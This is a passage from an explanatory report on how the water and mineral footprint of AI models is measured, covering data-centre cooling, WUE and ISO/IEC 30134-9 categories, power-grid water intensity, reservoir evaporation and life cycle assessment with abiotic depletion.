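# Measuring the water and material footprint of large AI models, and what a reporting standard would have to specify

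## What counts as the water and material footprint of an AI model

The water and material footprint of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the amount of water and mineral resources used to build and run it. The water goes mostly to cooling data centres and the power stations that supply them, and chip factories also use water to process silicon. The materials are the copper, gold, tin and other elements in the hardware and, under some definitions, the rock dug up to obtain them. No single instrument measures either total, because the mine, the factory, the power station and the data centre usually belong to different companies. Anyone estimating a footprint therefore has to combine measurements with assumptions and decide what to include.

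Developers have published figures for energy and carbon more readily than for water. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* that model cards, the fact sheets developers release with a model, routinely give carbon emissions but leave out water.

### From a prompt to a scrapheap

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text travels to a data centre, where a server runs the model. The server does the heavy arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips or cards built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's DGX H100 server, for example, holds two ordinary processors, 32 memory modules and six power supplies in addition to its eight GPUs, according to the parts list in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the French laboratory Kyutai developed a speech model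 called Moshi.

Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat, which the data centre has to move outdoors. In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) follows this heat through a series of fluid loops to a final device on the roof or in the grounds. That device may be an open cooling tower, which can evaporate a great deal of water, or a dry cooler, which evaporates none but usually uses more electricity.

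Generating the electricity also uses water. Coal, gas and nuclear plants need cooling, and the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to evaporation. Factories use ultrapure water to make the accelerators from silicon wafers, and other factories make the circuit boards and power supplies from metals that must first be mined and refined.

The chain ends when the operator replaces the server. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the resulting electronic waste to competitive pressure to install each new generation of accelerators. What happens to the old ones is poorly documented. López-Rauhut and colleagues left disposal out of their calculation because they lacked reliable data, and *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) reports the same gap.

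### Training and inference

Answering that prompt is inference, the use of a finished model. Before that, developers train the model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until its outputs improve. A given model is trained once and then runs inference for every prompt.

For GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, Li and colleagues took 1,287 megawatt-hours as the training energy and assumed 0.004 kilowatt-hours of server energy for a medium-length request. On those numbers, the total energy used for inference exceeds the training energy after about 320 million requests. The figures are far too old to apply to a current system, but they show why it matters whether a "per prompt" figure includes a share of the training.

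"Training" can mean only the run that produces the released model, or it can also include the many experiments developers run first, some of which fail. For Moshi, the final runs took less than 4% of the project's total computation, so the footprint of the whole project would be more than 25 times that of the final runs alone.

### Withdrawal, consumption and three places where water goes

Water withdrawal is water taken from a river, aquifer or public supply, whether or not it later goes back. Water consumption is the part that does not return to the local source, mostly because it evaporates. Evaporated water falls again as rain, but quite possibly somewhere else.

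Water withdrawal and consumption are fairly close in a cooling tower with good-quality water. Li and colleagues put consumption at roughly 80% of withdrawal, with the rest drained to remove accumulated minerals. The gap is much larger at power stations, since many plants pass river water through once and return it warmer. Li and colleagues give US averages of about 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour. A figure for water "use" that doesn't specify withdrawal or consumption could therefore be ambiguous by a factor of fourteen. A data centre's own meter records the water entering the site. As Masanet notes, this is less than the utility withdrew if the pipes leak, and more than the site consumed if some of the water goes down the drain.

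Even "consumption" has more than one official meaning. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which compiles national water statistics, defines it in *Water Use Terminology* as water that evaporates, enters products or crops, or is drunk by people and livestock. This definition excludes water that ends up in a different river basin, even though the original basin has lost it. A USGS glossary gives the usual definition and a second one that also counts water too contaminated for further use. In *Consistent Terminology and Reporting Are Needed to Describe Water Quantity Use*, Grubert, Rogers and Sanders found in a case study of the US energy system that fairly minor changes of definition could halve the reported consumption.

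Researchers classify AI's water use by where it occurs. On-site water is used at the data centre, mainly for cooling. Electricity water is used at the power stations that supply the data centre. Embodied water is used to make the hardware and the building, and is spread over their working life. Many papers call these scopes 1, 2 and 3, a scheme that *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) adapts from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for corporate carbon accounting.

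The borrowed scheme fits carbon better than it fits water. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, but the effect of using a litre of water depends on the basin it comes from, and a power station may be in a much wetter or drier basin than the data centre it supplies. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) stresses that water used on site typically comes from the municipal supply and is fit to drink, while power stations use non-potable water. Adding the litres together hides this difference. Totals rarely include embodied water, because chip makers publish so little about it.

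Comparisons with food also need to distinguish blue water, which is in rivers, lakes and aquifers, from green water, which is rain held in the soil that plants draw on directly. Li and colleagues point out that AI's footprint is mostly blue, while agriculture's is mostly green. The popular comparison between a chatbot's cooling water and the water "in" a hamburger usually ignores this difference. The hamburger figure includes rain that fell on the cattle's feed crops, and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimates that less than 2% of the meat's total may come from public water systems.

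### Two ratios for a data centre

Operators summarise a site's efficiency with two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) covers electricity and water usage effectiveness (WUE) covers on-site water:

PUE = total electricity used by the data centre ÷ electricity used by its computing equipment

WUE = litres of on-site water ÷ kilowatt-hours used by its computing equipment

If a site's computing equipment uses 100 million kilowatt-hours in a year, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses bring the total to 120 million, its PUE is 1.2. If the site takes in 50 million litres of water that year, its WUE is 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. But if 10 million of those litres leave as wastewater, the site could instead count only the water it consumes and report a WUE of 0.4. Masanet finds both versions in use. The Green Grid, the industry group that introduced WUE in 2011, asked only for "annual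 water usage". The later international standard has one category that counts all incoming water and another that subtracts water leaving the site for certain kinds of reuse.

WUE as operators normally quote it leaves out the water consumed in generating electricity, so a data centre with a WUE of zero may still depend on a good deal of water. To estimate that water, an analyst needs the electricity water intensity (often abbreviated EWIF), which is the litres consumed per kilowatt-hour generated. At the US average of 3.1 litres, the imaginary site's 120 million kilowatt-hours would account for some 372 million litres, more than seven times the amount metered on site.

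### Life cycle assessment

Researchers use life cycle assessment (LCA) to include manufacturing and mining in the footprint. LCA adds up a product's environmental impacts from mining to disposal. The analyst first chooses a functional unit, the thing the footprint is stated for. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* uses the production of one graphics card, while López-Rauhut and colleagues chose the development and public release of a speech model that responds within 200 milliseconds. The analyst then sets the system boundary, the list of processes to include and leave out. For the processes inside the boundary, the analyst compiles an inventory of physical flows, such as kilowatt-hours, litres and kilograms of each metal, and converts them into scores for impact categories such as climate change, water consumption or mineral depletion.

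The choice of boundary can by itself change a result greatly. *Expert Assessment* (2025) compares figures from two companies. Google's figure for a median Gemini text prompt is 0.26 millilitres, counting only on-site water. Mistral's is 45 millilitres for a Le Chat query of 400 tokens (word fragments), and it includes indirect water. Mistral's figure is about 170 times Google's. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the systems or the prompts, but how much cannot be determined from these two figures alone.

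When models share a facility or machine, its footprint must also be allocated among them, usually by time of use. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) uses 574,564 GPU-hours to calculate Lucie's share of Jean Zay, the supercomputer on which it was trained and which many research projects use. For Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues counted 3.26 million GPU-hours and assumed that a GPU lasts four years and works 60% of the time, or about 21,000 hours in all. The project is therefore assigned the manufacturing footprint of roughly 155 GPUs. Assuming a life of six years, as *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) does for Google's TPUs, would reduce that to about 103 GPUs, even though the hardware and the project's use of it would be the same.

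### Three ways to count metal

The simplest measure of materials is the mass of each element in the device. A laboratory can determine it, and it is the right number for a recycler, but it gives little information about what was needed to obtain the metal.

*Rock-to-Metal Ratio* (Nassar, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) calculates the rock-to-metal ratio for 25 commodities, which is the ore miners extract plus the waste rock they remove to reach it, divided by the refined metal produced. Where one mine yields several metals, the paper divides the rock among them according to the revenue each brings in. The USGS, which developed the measure with Apple, gives global averages of 9 to 1 for iron and about 3,000,000 to 1 for gold. Our World in Data's *Rock-to-metal ratios of mined materials* lists 513 for copper and 22,378 for silver. Moving more rock does not always cause more harm. Nassar and colleagues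 contrast a titanium operation that moves large volumes of fairly inert sand, much of which goes back into the pit, with an underground nickel mine that moves less rock but may leak acid from its waste.

The third measure is abiotic depletion. Abiotic resources, as Jabara and Manzardo (2026), in *Abiotic depletion potential*, define them, are the non-renewable minerals and fossil fuels that people can obtain only by extraction from the Earth's crust. The index weights each element by its scarcity relative to antimony (chemical symbol Sb), and its unit is the kilogram of antimony equivalent, or kg Sb eq. For an element i, the weight is

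ADP(i) = [P(i) ÷ R(i)²] ÷ [P(Sb) ÷ R(Sb)²]

where P is the world's annual production and R is the estimated quantity in the crust. Because R enters as a square, an element half as abundant as another scores four times as high at the same rate of production. The analyst multiplies the kilograms of each element extracted by its weight and adds up the results. The weights span a huge range: van Oers, Guinée and Heijungs (2019), in *Abiotic resource depletion potentials (ADPs) for elements revisited*, put aluminium at around 10⁻⁸, chromium at around 10⁻³ and gold at around 10³.

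A hypothetical server part containing 10 kilograms of aluminium and one gram of gold shows how much the measures differ. The rock figures use Our World in Data's ratio of 7 to 1 for aluminium and the USGS figure for gold.

| Measure | 10 kg of aluminium | 1 g of gold |
|---|---|---|
| Mass in the device | 10 kg | 0.001 kg |
| Rock moved | about 70 kg | about 3,000 kg |
| Abiotic depletion | about 0.0000001 kg Sb eq | about 1 kg Sb eq |

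The gold is a negligible share of the part's mass but accounts for nearly all of its depletion score. Depletion scores deserve some caution because a small error in the amount of gold can outweigh the contribution of every other material.

The index also depends on choices that no experiment can settle. In *The Abiotic Depletion Potential*, van Oers and Guinée (2016) say that no scientifically "correct" method exists. They measure reserves by the total amount in the Earth's crust, while others prefer to count only deposits that miners could plausibly work, and they leave out recyclable metal already in use. They also separate depletion from criticality, which concerns how essential a metal is and how secure its supply is, so a metal may have a low depletion score even if one government could halt its export.

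### Why electricity is a poor stand-in

Energy use is the easiest of these quantities to meter, but it cannot stand in for water use because the amount of water used per kilowatt-hour varies so much. *How much water does AI consume?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a range of 1.8 to 12 litres per kilowatt-hour of server energy across Microsoft's data centres, with Ireland lowest and Washington State highest. The amount also varies by hour and season, because evaporative cooling depends on the weather and grids change their mix of power stations.

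Carbon emissions are also a poor guide to water consumption. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated the water consumption and emissions of developing Moshi on different national grids, with the same electricity demand. In Poland, which burns a lot of coal, development would have consumed 6.9 million litres of water and emitted about 3,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In Sweden, which relies on hydroelectric and nuclear power, emissions would have fallen to 183 tonnes, but water consumption would have risen to 26.9 million litres. The Swedish water figure is less certain than the Polish one because it depends on how much reservoir evaporation an analyst attributes to electricity generation.

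Most of the mineral impact occurs during manufacturing, before the servers are used. In the Moshi assessment, manufacturing accounted for about 2% of the primary energy but about 97% of the abiotic depletion, so measuring only the servers' electricity use would have missed nearly all of the mineral impact. Such measurements could even mislead, because an operator who scraps working servers for more efficient ones may use less electricity per prompt but more metal.

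The evidence on these footprints comes from water meters, power grid models, outside estimates, developers' own figures, chemical analysis of chips, life cycle assessments, national totals and audits of company disclosures. Each kind raises the same questions about what was measured, what was assumed and what was left out.

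## Water meters at data centres

Water meters give the most direct evidence of how much water a data centre uses, and their readings vary widely. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group in California, found that withdrawals by individual data centres range from 270 gallons a day (about 1,000 litres) to 3.9 million gallons (about 15 million litres). Some sites are much bigger than others, but two sites of the same size can also differ greatly because one may evaporate water for cooling while the other does not.

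### How heat leaves the building

Heat leaves a data centre in two stages, which Li and colleagues call server-level and facility-level cooling. In the first stage, air or a liquid carries heat away from the chips, and no water evaporates. In the second, equipment on the roof or in the grounds passes the heat to the outdoor air, and the site can lose a lot of water.

In a cooling tower, warm water from the building trickles down through a stream of outdoor air. A little of it evaporates, which cools the rest, and pumps send the rest back inside to collect more heat. To keep minerals from building up, the operator drains some of the water, called blowdown, and replaces it. The replacement water has to be clean enough not to clog the pipes or feed bacteria, so it is often drinking water.

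Evaporation-assisted air cooling sends outdoor air through the server rooms, and the operator adds water only when that air is too hot or too dry. Microsoft's temperature threshold is 29.4°C, according to Priest and Solomon in *Inside Microsoft’s two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*. Amazon's is about 29°C, according to Techzine's *Amazon says its data centers use significantly less water than its competitors*.

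A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing air across sealed pipes so that nothing evaporates. This may not cool enough in hot weather, so some sites add refrigeration machines, called chillers, and use more electricity. Hybrid coolers run dry for much of the year and evaporate water in summer.

Priest and Solomon, who are Microsoft executives, give ranges for the yearly water use of a single Microsoft data centre by type of cooling system. A data centre with cooling towers uses 750 to 1,150 million litres, one with hybrid coolers uses 350 to 425 million, and one cooled with outdoor air uses zero to 300 million. Air-cooled chillers use no water for cooling. The ranges are per building, so they also reflect differences in size and climate.

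Many new AI servers have a closed liquid loop, in which coolant flows across the chips and returns without touching the air. The loop transfers its heat to other equipment, which may be a dry cooler or a cooling tower that evaporates millions of litres of water a day. Readers can therefore learn little about water use from an announcement of "closed-loop cooling" unless the operator also states what equipment receives the loop's heat.

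### How much water evaporation takes

Turning a litre of warm water into vapour absorbs about 2.4 megajoules (MJ) of heat, and one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone therefore takes

3.6 MJ ÷ 2.4 MJ per litre = 1.5 litres

Nearly all of a server's electricity becomes heat, so a site cooled entirely by evaporation should lose about 1.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, plus a little for the heat from its pumps and chillers. In cold weather a cooling tower loses less, because some of the heat leaves by warming the air.

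A site that draws in desert air can evaporate more water than its servers' heat alone would require, because the water also has to remove heat from the outdoor air. If evaporation cools the incoming air by 18°C and the servers then warm it by 12°C, the site evaporates one and a half times that amount, or about 2.25 litres per kilowatt-hour.

This arithmetic can be used to check published figures. Li and colleagues give a range of 1 to 9 litres evaporated per kilowatt-hour of server energy. Evaporating nine litres would absorb about 6 kilowatt-hours of heat, six times what the servers produce per kilowatt-hour they use, so the upper figure probably includes water used for something besides removing their heat.

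Blowdown adds to withdrawal without adding to consumption. Its volume depends on the cycles of concentration, which is the mineral concentration in the tower's water divided by that in the fresh supply. Let E be the water evaporated, B the blowdown and C the number of cycles. The fresh water, E + B, brings minerals in, and the blowdown carries them out at C times the concentration. When the two are in balance,

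E + B = C × B, so B = E ÷ (C − 1)

At five cycles of concentration, blowdown is a quarter of evaporation. For each kilowatt-hour of heat, the tower evaporates 1.5 litres and drains 0.375, so it withdraws 1.875 litres and consumes 80% of that. Li and colleagues give the same share for good-quality water. They say towers usually run at three to ten cycles, depending on the water, which would put the share between 67% and 90%. A tower running at three cycles withdraws about a third more water than one running at ten to evaporate the same amount.

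### From a meter reading to a WUE

The volume of water counted in a site's water usage effectiveness (WUE) depends partly on where the meter is. A meter on the main supply pipe also counts water for toilets and lawns, while one on the pipe feeding the cooling towers does not. To calculate consumption, the operator must also meter or estimate the water that goes down the drain.

Even a large company may rely heavily on estimates. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) explains that the company uses utility bills for its largest sites, estimates withdrawals where it has no such data, and has no discharge meters at most sites. It uses water efficiency ratios to estimate a data centre's missing volumes. An analyst who divides one of those estimates by the site's electricity use will largely recover the ratio Microsoft assumed. As its data collection improved, Microsoft also found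 that it had missed some water in earlier years, and it revised its totals back to 2020.

*AI and Water* (Privette) cites a 2021 survey by the Uptime Institute, a data centre advisory body, in which only 51% of operators tracked water use at all and 10% did so at every site.

The utility that supplies the water usually has its own readings, which can reveal figures the operator has kept private. In The Dalles, Oregon, a legal dispute between a newspaper and the city ended when the city and Google agreed to disclose the company's annual water use. Latitude Media (2026) reports that Google used about 550 million gallons (2.1 billion litres) there in 2025. Such a volume is good evidence of the demand on a town's supply, but calculating a WUE also requires the energy used by the computing equipment.

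ISO/IEC 30134-9, *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 9* (2022), sets the international rules for WUE. It defines annual water use as the water entering the site minus the water leaving it, but its three categories differ in which flows count.

| Category | Water counted as input | Water subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic) | All water physically entering the site | None |
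| 2 (intermediate) | All water physically entering the site | Water leaving for non-industrial reuse |
| 3 (advanced) | Water physically entering the site, except rainwater, plus water consumed in producing its energy | Water leaving for industrial or non-industrial reuse |

"Reuse" here means that someone outside the data centre uses the water for another purpose. Blowdown sent to a sewer and not reused still counts as water used. So although the standard describes WUE as a measure of consumption, its basic category measures withdrawal.

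The choice of category makes a large difference to the reported WUE. For example, a site might have a PUE of 1.2, electricity with the US average water intensity of 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, and a cooling tower that runs at five cycles and removes exactly the servers' heat. If its blowdown goes to a sewer, its category 1 WUE is about 1.9. An operator that counts only evaporated water would report 1.5. Category 3 would give about 5.6, because it adds 3.7 litres for the electricity.

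Operators also differ over which uses of water they count in the ratio. Microsoft counts water for cooling and humidification. SDIA's *Water Usage Effectiveness (WUE)* also includes water for generating electricity on site, which could make a large difference at a data centre with its own power plant.

Categories 1 and 2 count a litre of drinking water and a litre of treated wastewater equally. In Singapore, where 99% of the water withdrawn by Microsoft's data centres is recycled or otherwise non-potable, the WUE would be the same if all of it were drinking water. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's *Water Usage Proposal* (2025), a European industry agreement based on category 1, lets operators include rainwater in the total but not use it to reduce the total.

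### Why the annual average hides hot days

ISO/IEC 30134-9 requires at least twelve months of water and energy readings. This stops an operator from presenting low winter water use as typical of the whole year, but the average hides the days when the site needs the most water.

The amount of water a cooling tower needs depends on the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading from a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing past it. This is the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce in that air, and it rises with both heat and humidity. Desert air at 40°C and 15% humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 21°C. Air at 32°C and 75% humidity is cooler, but its wet-bulb temperature is about 28°C, so a tower cannot cool its water as far as it could in the desert air.

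Li and colleagues report that WUE at sites with cooling towers rises markedly with wet-bulb temperature. In mild weather, the tower sheds some of the heat by warming the air, and the chillers may not need to run. As the wet-bulb temperature rises, the tower relies more on evaporation, and any chillers that switch on add their own heat.

The swings are sharper at sites cooled by outdoor air, which use hardly any water until the air passes a set temperature. Amazon's worldwide average for 2025 was 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour, and TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* (2026) reports that the company relies on air 90% of the time. If it used all the water in the other 10% of hours, and the servers were equally busy all year, the rate in those hours was about 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, ten times the annual average and not far below the 1.5 litres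 expected if evaporation removed all the heat. A site with 100 megawatts of servers would draw 120,000 litres an hour at that rate.

The standard does provide for a "peak WUE" as a supplementary measure, but operators' headline figures are annual averages.

### What operators report

Published fleet averages differ by a factor of almost ten.

| Operator and region | Period | WUE (L/kWh) | Main cooling method |
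|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, worldwide | 2025 | 0.12 | Outdoor air, with water on hot days |
| Microsoft, worldwide | Year to June 2025 | 0.27 | Mostly low-water or zero-water systems |
| Microsoft, Americas | Year to June 2025 | 0.34 | As above |
| Microsoft, Asia Pacific | Year to June 2025 | 0.25 | As above |
| Microsoft, Europe, Middle East and Africa | Year to June 2025 | 0.03 | As above |
| Google, worldwide | Latest figure in Amazon's comparison | 1.15 | Evaporation at about two-thirds of sites |

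Amazon's figure comes from its *2025 Year in Review*. Quartz (2026) specifies that it counts litres drawn, so it measures withdrawal. Google's figure comes from a comparison published by Amazon, a competitor.

The gap between Google and Amazon is consistent with their choice of cooling. Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026) reports that roughly two-thirds of Google's data centres use evaporation, which Google defends partly on the grounds that air cooling takes about 10% more energy on average. Equinix, which rents out data centre space, reports a higher figure for its sites with evaporative cooling (1.41) than for all its sites (0.91) in 2025.

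An operator with a low WUE can still use a lot of water, and its total use can grow while its WUE stays the same. Amazon's data centres have a very low WUE but used about 9.5 billion litres in 2025. Google's water consumption rose 34% that year to 10.9 billion gallons (about 41 billion litres), according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

Comparisons with an "industry average" deserve caution because estimates of that average differ. Amazon says it is seven times more water-efficient than the industry average, which it calculated itself as 0.84. Privette gives an average of about 1.8, which would make Amazon fifteen times more efficient.

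Fleet averages also depend on which sites the company includes. Microsoft counts only data centres that it fully owns and that have run for twelve months. Its Asia Pacific figure rose from 0.03 to 0.25 in one year. Microsoft does not give a reason alongside the figures, but new sites entering the average could cause such a rise even if no existing site changed its water use.

Its fact sheet also lists water withdrawal and electricity use for 29 locations. The last column below divides water withdrawal by electricity use. This ratio is not a true WUE, because the electricity figure includes cooling and other overheads as well as computing.

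| Location | Climate | Electricity (million kWh) | Water withdrawn (million litres) | Litres per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Cool and damp | 1,309 | 18 | 0.01 |
| Boydton, Virginia | Warm, humid summers | 3,114 | 362 | 0.12 |
| San Antonio, Texas | Long, hot summers | 1,441 | 420 | 0.29 |
| Quincy, Washington | Dry, with hot summers | 1,382 | 1,292 | 0.94 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | Hot desert | 954 | 981 | 1.03 |
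| Singapore | Hot and humid all year | 339 | 423 | 1.25 |
| Jakarta | Hot and humid all year | 22 | 84 | 3.79 |

Phoenix withdrew about 75 times as much water per kilowatt-hour as Dublin. Climate clearly matters, but it cannot explain all the differences between sites. San Antonio has longer, hotter summers than Quincy, yet it withdrew less than a third as much per kilowatt-hour. The cooling equipment presumably differs, but the table does not list it. Operating practice also matters. Priest and Solomon credit better control of temperature and humidity with a 23% improvement in WUE at the Phoenix sites in one year.

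The Jakarta figure is twice what a cooling tower running at five cycles of concentration should withdraw. The site used very little electricity, so water used for other purposes may account for much of the ratio, or the volume may be one of Microsoft's estimates.

Across all 29 locations, withdrawals come to about 0.30 litres per kilowatt-hour of total electricity. Multiplying by Microsoft's worldwide PUE of 1.17 converts this to 0.35 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, about 30% above the WUE of 0.27 that the company reports for the same year. The difference could come from wastewater, water used for purposes other than cooling, or newer sites that the WUE leaves out, but it is not possible to tell which from the published figures.

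The headline number covers only the listed sites, which account for 36% of the water that Microsoft withdrew as a company and 43% of its electricity. Most of the rest went to leased data centres, offices and other premises, for which Microsoft publishes no WUE.

### Designs advertised as using no cooling water

In 2024 Microsoft introduced a data centre design for AI that, according to Priest and Solomon, evaporates no water for cooling at either stage. Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) estimates that each such site avoids using 125 million litres of water a year. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by January 2026 the company had deployed the system in several states, including Wisconsin and Georgia. In June its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared the yearly water use of its newest AI data centres to that of a restaurant, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft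 says new AI data centers use as little water* (2026).

These are design estimates and company statements rather than meter readings. Microsoft's 2026 fact sheet covers the year to June 2025, has no entry for Wisconsin and does not break down a location's figures by data centre design. Its entry for Atlanta, Georgia, works out at 1.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, but the data do not show whether the new design used any of that water.

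Better operating evidence comes from older sites in cool places. The Dublin data centres used 18 million litres of water and 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in a year, which shows that a very large group of data centres can run on almost no water. It doesn't show that the new design performs as promised in a Georgia summer, although there is no physical reason to doubt that a dry system can avoid evaporation if the operator accepts a higher electricity bill. Even then, "zero water" refers to cooling, and the site still needs water to fill its loop and supply taps and toilets for its staff.

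### What a site's meters cannot measure

A water meter records the combined use of every machine in the building, including those that store email or stream video. To estimate one model's share, an analyst usually multiplies the energy its servers used by the site's WUE. This assumes that every kilowatt-hour needed the same amount of water, but a liquid-cooled AI hall may share a site with older, air-cooled halls that use quite different amounts.

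An annual average can also misstate a run's water use because a site's use can vary during the year. If a training run uses 10 million kilowatt-hours of computing energy at a site that resembles Amazon's average, the annual WUE of 0.12 assigns it 1.2 million litres. If the site uses water only in hot weather, the same run could need almost none in January and several times the assigned amount in a hot July. Hourly readings of water and energy would reduce this error, and separate meters for each hall would help with mixed cooling, but the operator would still need to record which servers ran the model.

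The meters also cannot record the water used at chip factories and power stations. ISO/IEC 30134-9 includes power stations' water in category 3, but the operator has to calculate it from the site's energy use and the water intensity of the electricity.

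## Water used to generate the electricity

Generating a data centre's electricity often consumes more water than the site itself does. The amount is much less certain than on-site use, because analysts have to model it from the kinds of power station on the grid.

### From power stations to a grid average

Coal and nuclear plants boil water to drive a turbine and then have to cool the steam, usually by evaporating water. Gas plants generally need less, because the burning gas drives one turbine directly. Wind turbines need no water, and solar panels need only a little for washing.

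*The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) assigns each type of power plant a water consumption factor, in litres per kilowatt-hour generated. The table applies these factors to an imaginary grid.

| Plant type | Litres per kWh | Share of generation | Contribution (L/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.7 | 40% | 0.28 |
| Coal | 1.9 | 20% | 0.38 |
| Nuclear | 2.5 | 20% | 0.50 |
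| Hydropower | 8.0 | 10% | 0.80 |
| Wind | 0.0 | 10% | 0.00 |
| Whole grid | | 100% | 1.96 |

The grid's electricity water intensity is the sum of the last column. The rest of the calculation is one multiplication:

Electricity water = computing energy × PUE × electricity water intensity

The first two terms give the site's total electricity, which was 120 million kilowatt-hours for the imaginary data centre described earlier. Generating it would use about 235 million litres of water on this grid, compared with 372 million at the US average.

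People often express the water used to generate a data centre's electricity as a multiple of the water used on site, but the multiples vary widely. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government research centre, put it at 12 times for American data centres in 2023, according to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. *Data Centers Consume 80-215% More Water When Power Generation Is Included* (2026), by the advocacy group Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, puts it at roughly one to two times. A high multiple can mean that the grid uses a lot of water or that the site evaporates very little. Meta's multiple was above 20 in 2024, according to Latitude Media, yet the company's own figures for 2023 work out at 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity, not far above the US average.

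### Disagreement over the US average

Even that average is disputed. Li and colleagues used 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour and noted that LBNL had reported 4.35, 39% higher. To apply the same method to every location, they took the lower number from the World Resources Institute's *Guidance for Calculating Water Use Embedded in Purchased Electricity*, which has factors for countries and US regions. Their values range from about 1.3 in Texas to 9.5 in Washington State. A training run that draws 12 million kilowatt-hours would account for 15 million litres at the Texas rate, 114 million at the Washington rate, and 38 million or 52 million at the two national averages.

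Masanet found national averages as low as 1.11 and as high as 7.6 in studies of US data centres. The lowest leaves out hydropower. The highest is a projection for 2030 that relies, through reports from 2016 and 2003, on data collected between 1995 and 2000. These data probably overstate the water that fossil and nuclear plants consume today. *Water withdrawal and consumption trends for thermoelectric-power plants* (2025), a USGS study, found that their total consumption fell between 2008 and 2020, largely because other kinds of generation replaced coal.

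The records behind the factors also have gaps. US plants above 100 megawatts must report their water consumption to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, but smaller plants need not. Siddik, Chini and Marston (*Water and Carbon Footprints of Electricity Are Sensitive to Geographical Attribution Methods*, 2020) assigned each small plant the median for its fuel. Another USGS study, *Impact of thermoelectric power plant operations and water use reporting methods* (2025), describes inconsistencies in the data that plants report.

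Most factors also count only the water consumed in operating the power plant. Siddik and colleagues estimate that this is about two-thirds of the water consumed over the life cycle of electricity generation, so including fuel production and plant construction would raise a typical figure by about half.

### Evaporation from reservoirs

Hydropower causes the largest disagreements, because analysts have to decide how much of a reservoir's evaporation belongs to the electricity.

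Analysts must first choose between gross evaporation, which is all the water that evaporates from the reservoir's surface, and net evaporation, which subtracts what the river and its valley would have lost without the dam. They must then divide the loss among the reservoir's purposes, which may include irrigation, flood control and recreation. In a US example that Masanet cites, attributing all of the gross evaporation to electricity gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour, while dividing the net evaporation equally among the reservoir's uses gives 4.32. On the imaginary grid above, where dams supply only a tenth of the power, the first method would make the average 9.6 litres per kilowatt-hour and the second 1.6.

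The argument for attributing some evaporation to electricity is that the water has left the basin because of a dam built mainly for power. *Water consumption from hydropower plants* (Bakken et al., 2013) recounts that the hydropower industry has objected to the high figures, partly because they threaten its reputation and new investment. The industry also has a substantive objection, since reservoirs store water and supply other users, and a method that counts only their losses misses much of what they do. Bakken, Killingtveit and Alfredsen concluded that it was hard to propose "typical values" for hydropower.

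Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, set the water factor for hydroelectricity to zero, reasoning that running a hydroelectric plant hardly changes how much its reservoir evaporates. This is sensible for estimating the effect of connecting a new data centre to an existing grid. It is less convincing for allocating the water already lost, because it would assign no evaporation to electricity even where a dam exists only to generate it.

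For 472 large US data centres, Guidi and Dominici found that changing the hydropower water factor from 8.0 litres per kilowatt-hour to zero cut the estimated water used to generate their electricity by 43%, although their figures imply that dams supplied only about a tenth of the power. Their state-by-state results need care because Washington's figure works out at about 17 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is impossible if no plant type exceeds 8, and the 15 states listed add up to more than the national total. The state table presumably uses a higher hydropower factor than the paper lists.

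Readers often cannot tell which convention a study uses. Masanet found that 85% of the studies estimating the water used to generate electricity neither mentioned hydropower's role in their water factors nor explained how they counted reservoir evaporation.

### Which power stations to count

Electricity from many plants mixes on the grid, so nobody can trace the electricity a server uses to a particular plant. Siddik and colleagues therefore compared seven ways of choosing which plants to count as serving a city, such as those in its state, its river basin or the area of its balancing authority (the organisation that matches supply with demand in part of the grid). All seven methods used the same plant data, and none gave consistently higher or lower results than the others. Results varied most for cities in the Southwest, probably because very different kinds of plant operate close together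 there. Siddik and colleagues conclude that no single method is "correct".

Drawing the boundary around the grid is useful because it follows the network that carries the electricity. State boundaries are useful to regulators, and river basin boundaries to people concerned about a particular river, but electricity flows across both.

The usual method assigns every customer the average water use per kilowatt-hour of all the plants inside the boundary. It needs only published data, and the customers' shares add up to the total, so it suits annual accounts. But the extra demand from a new data centre falls on the marginal plants, those with output to spare, because wind and solar farms already produce what the weather allows and nuclear plants mostly run near full power. If the marginal plants burn gas, the extra water used on the imaginary grid is 0.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, compared with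 the average of 1.96.

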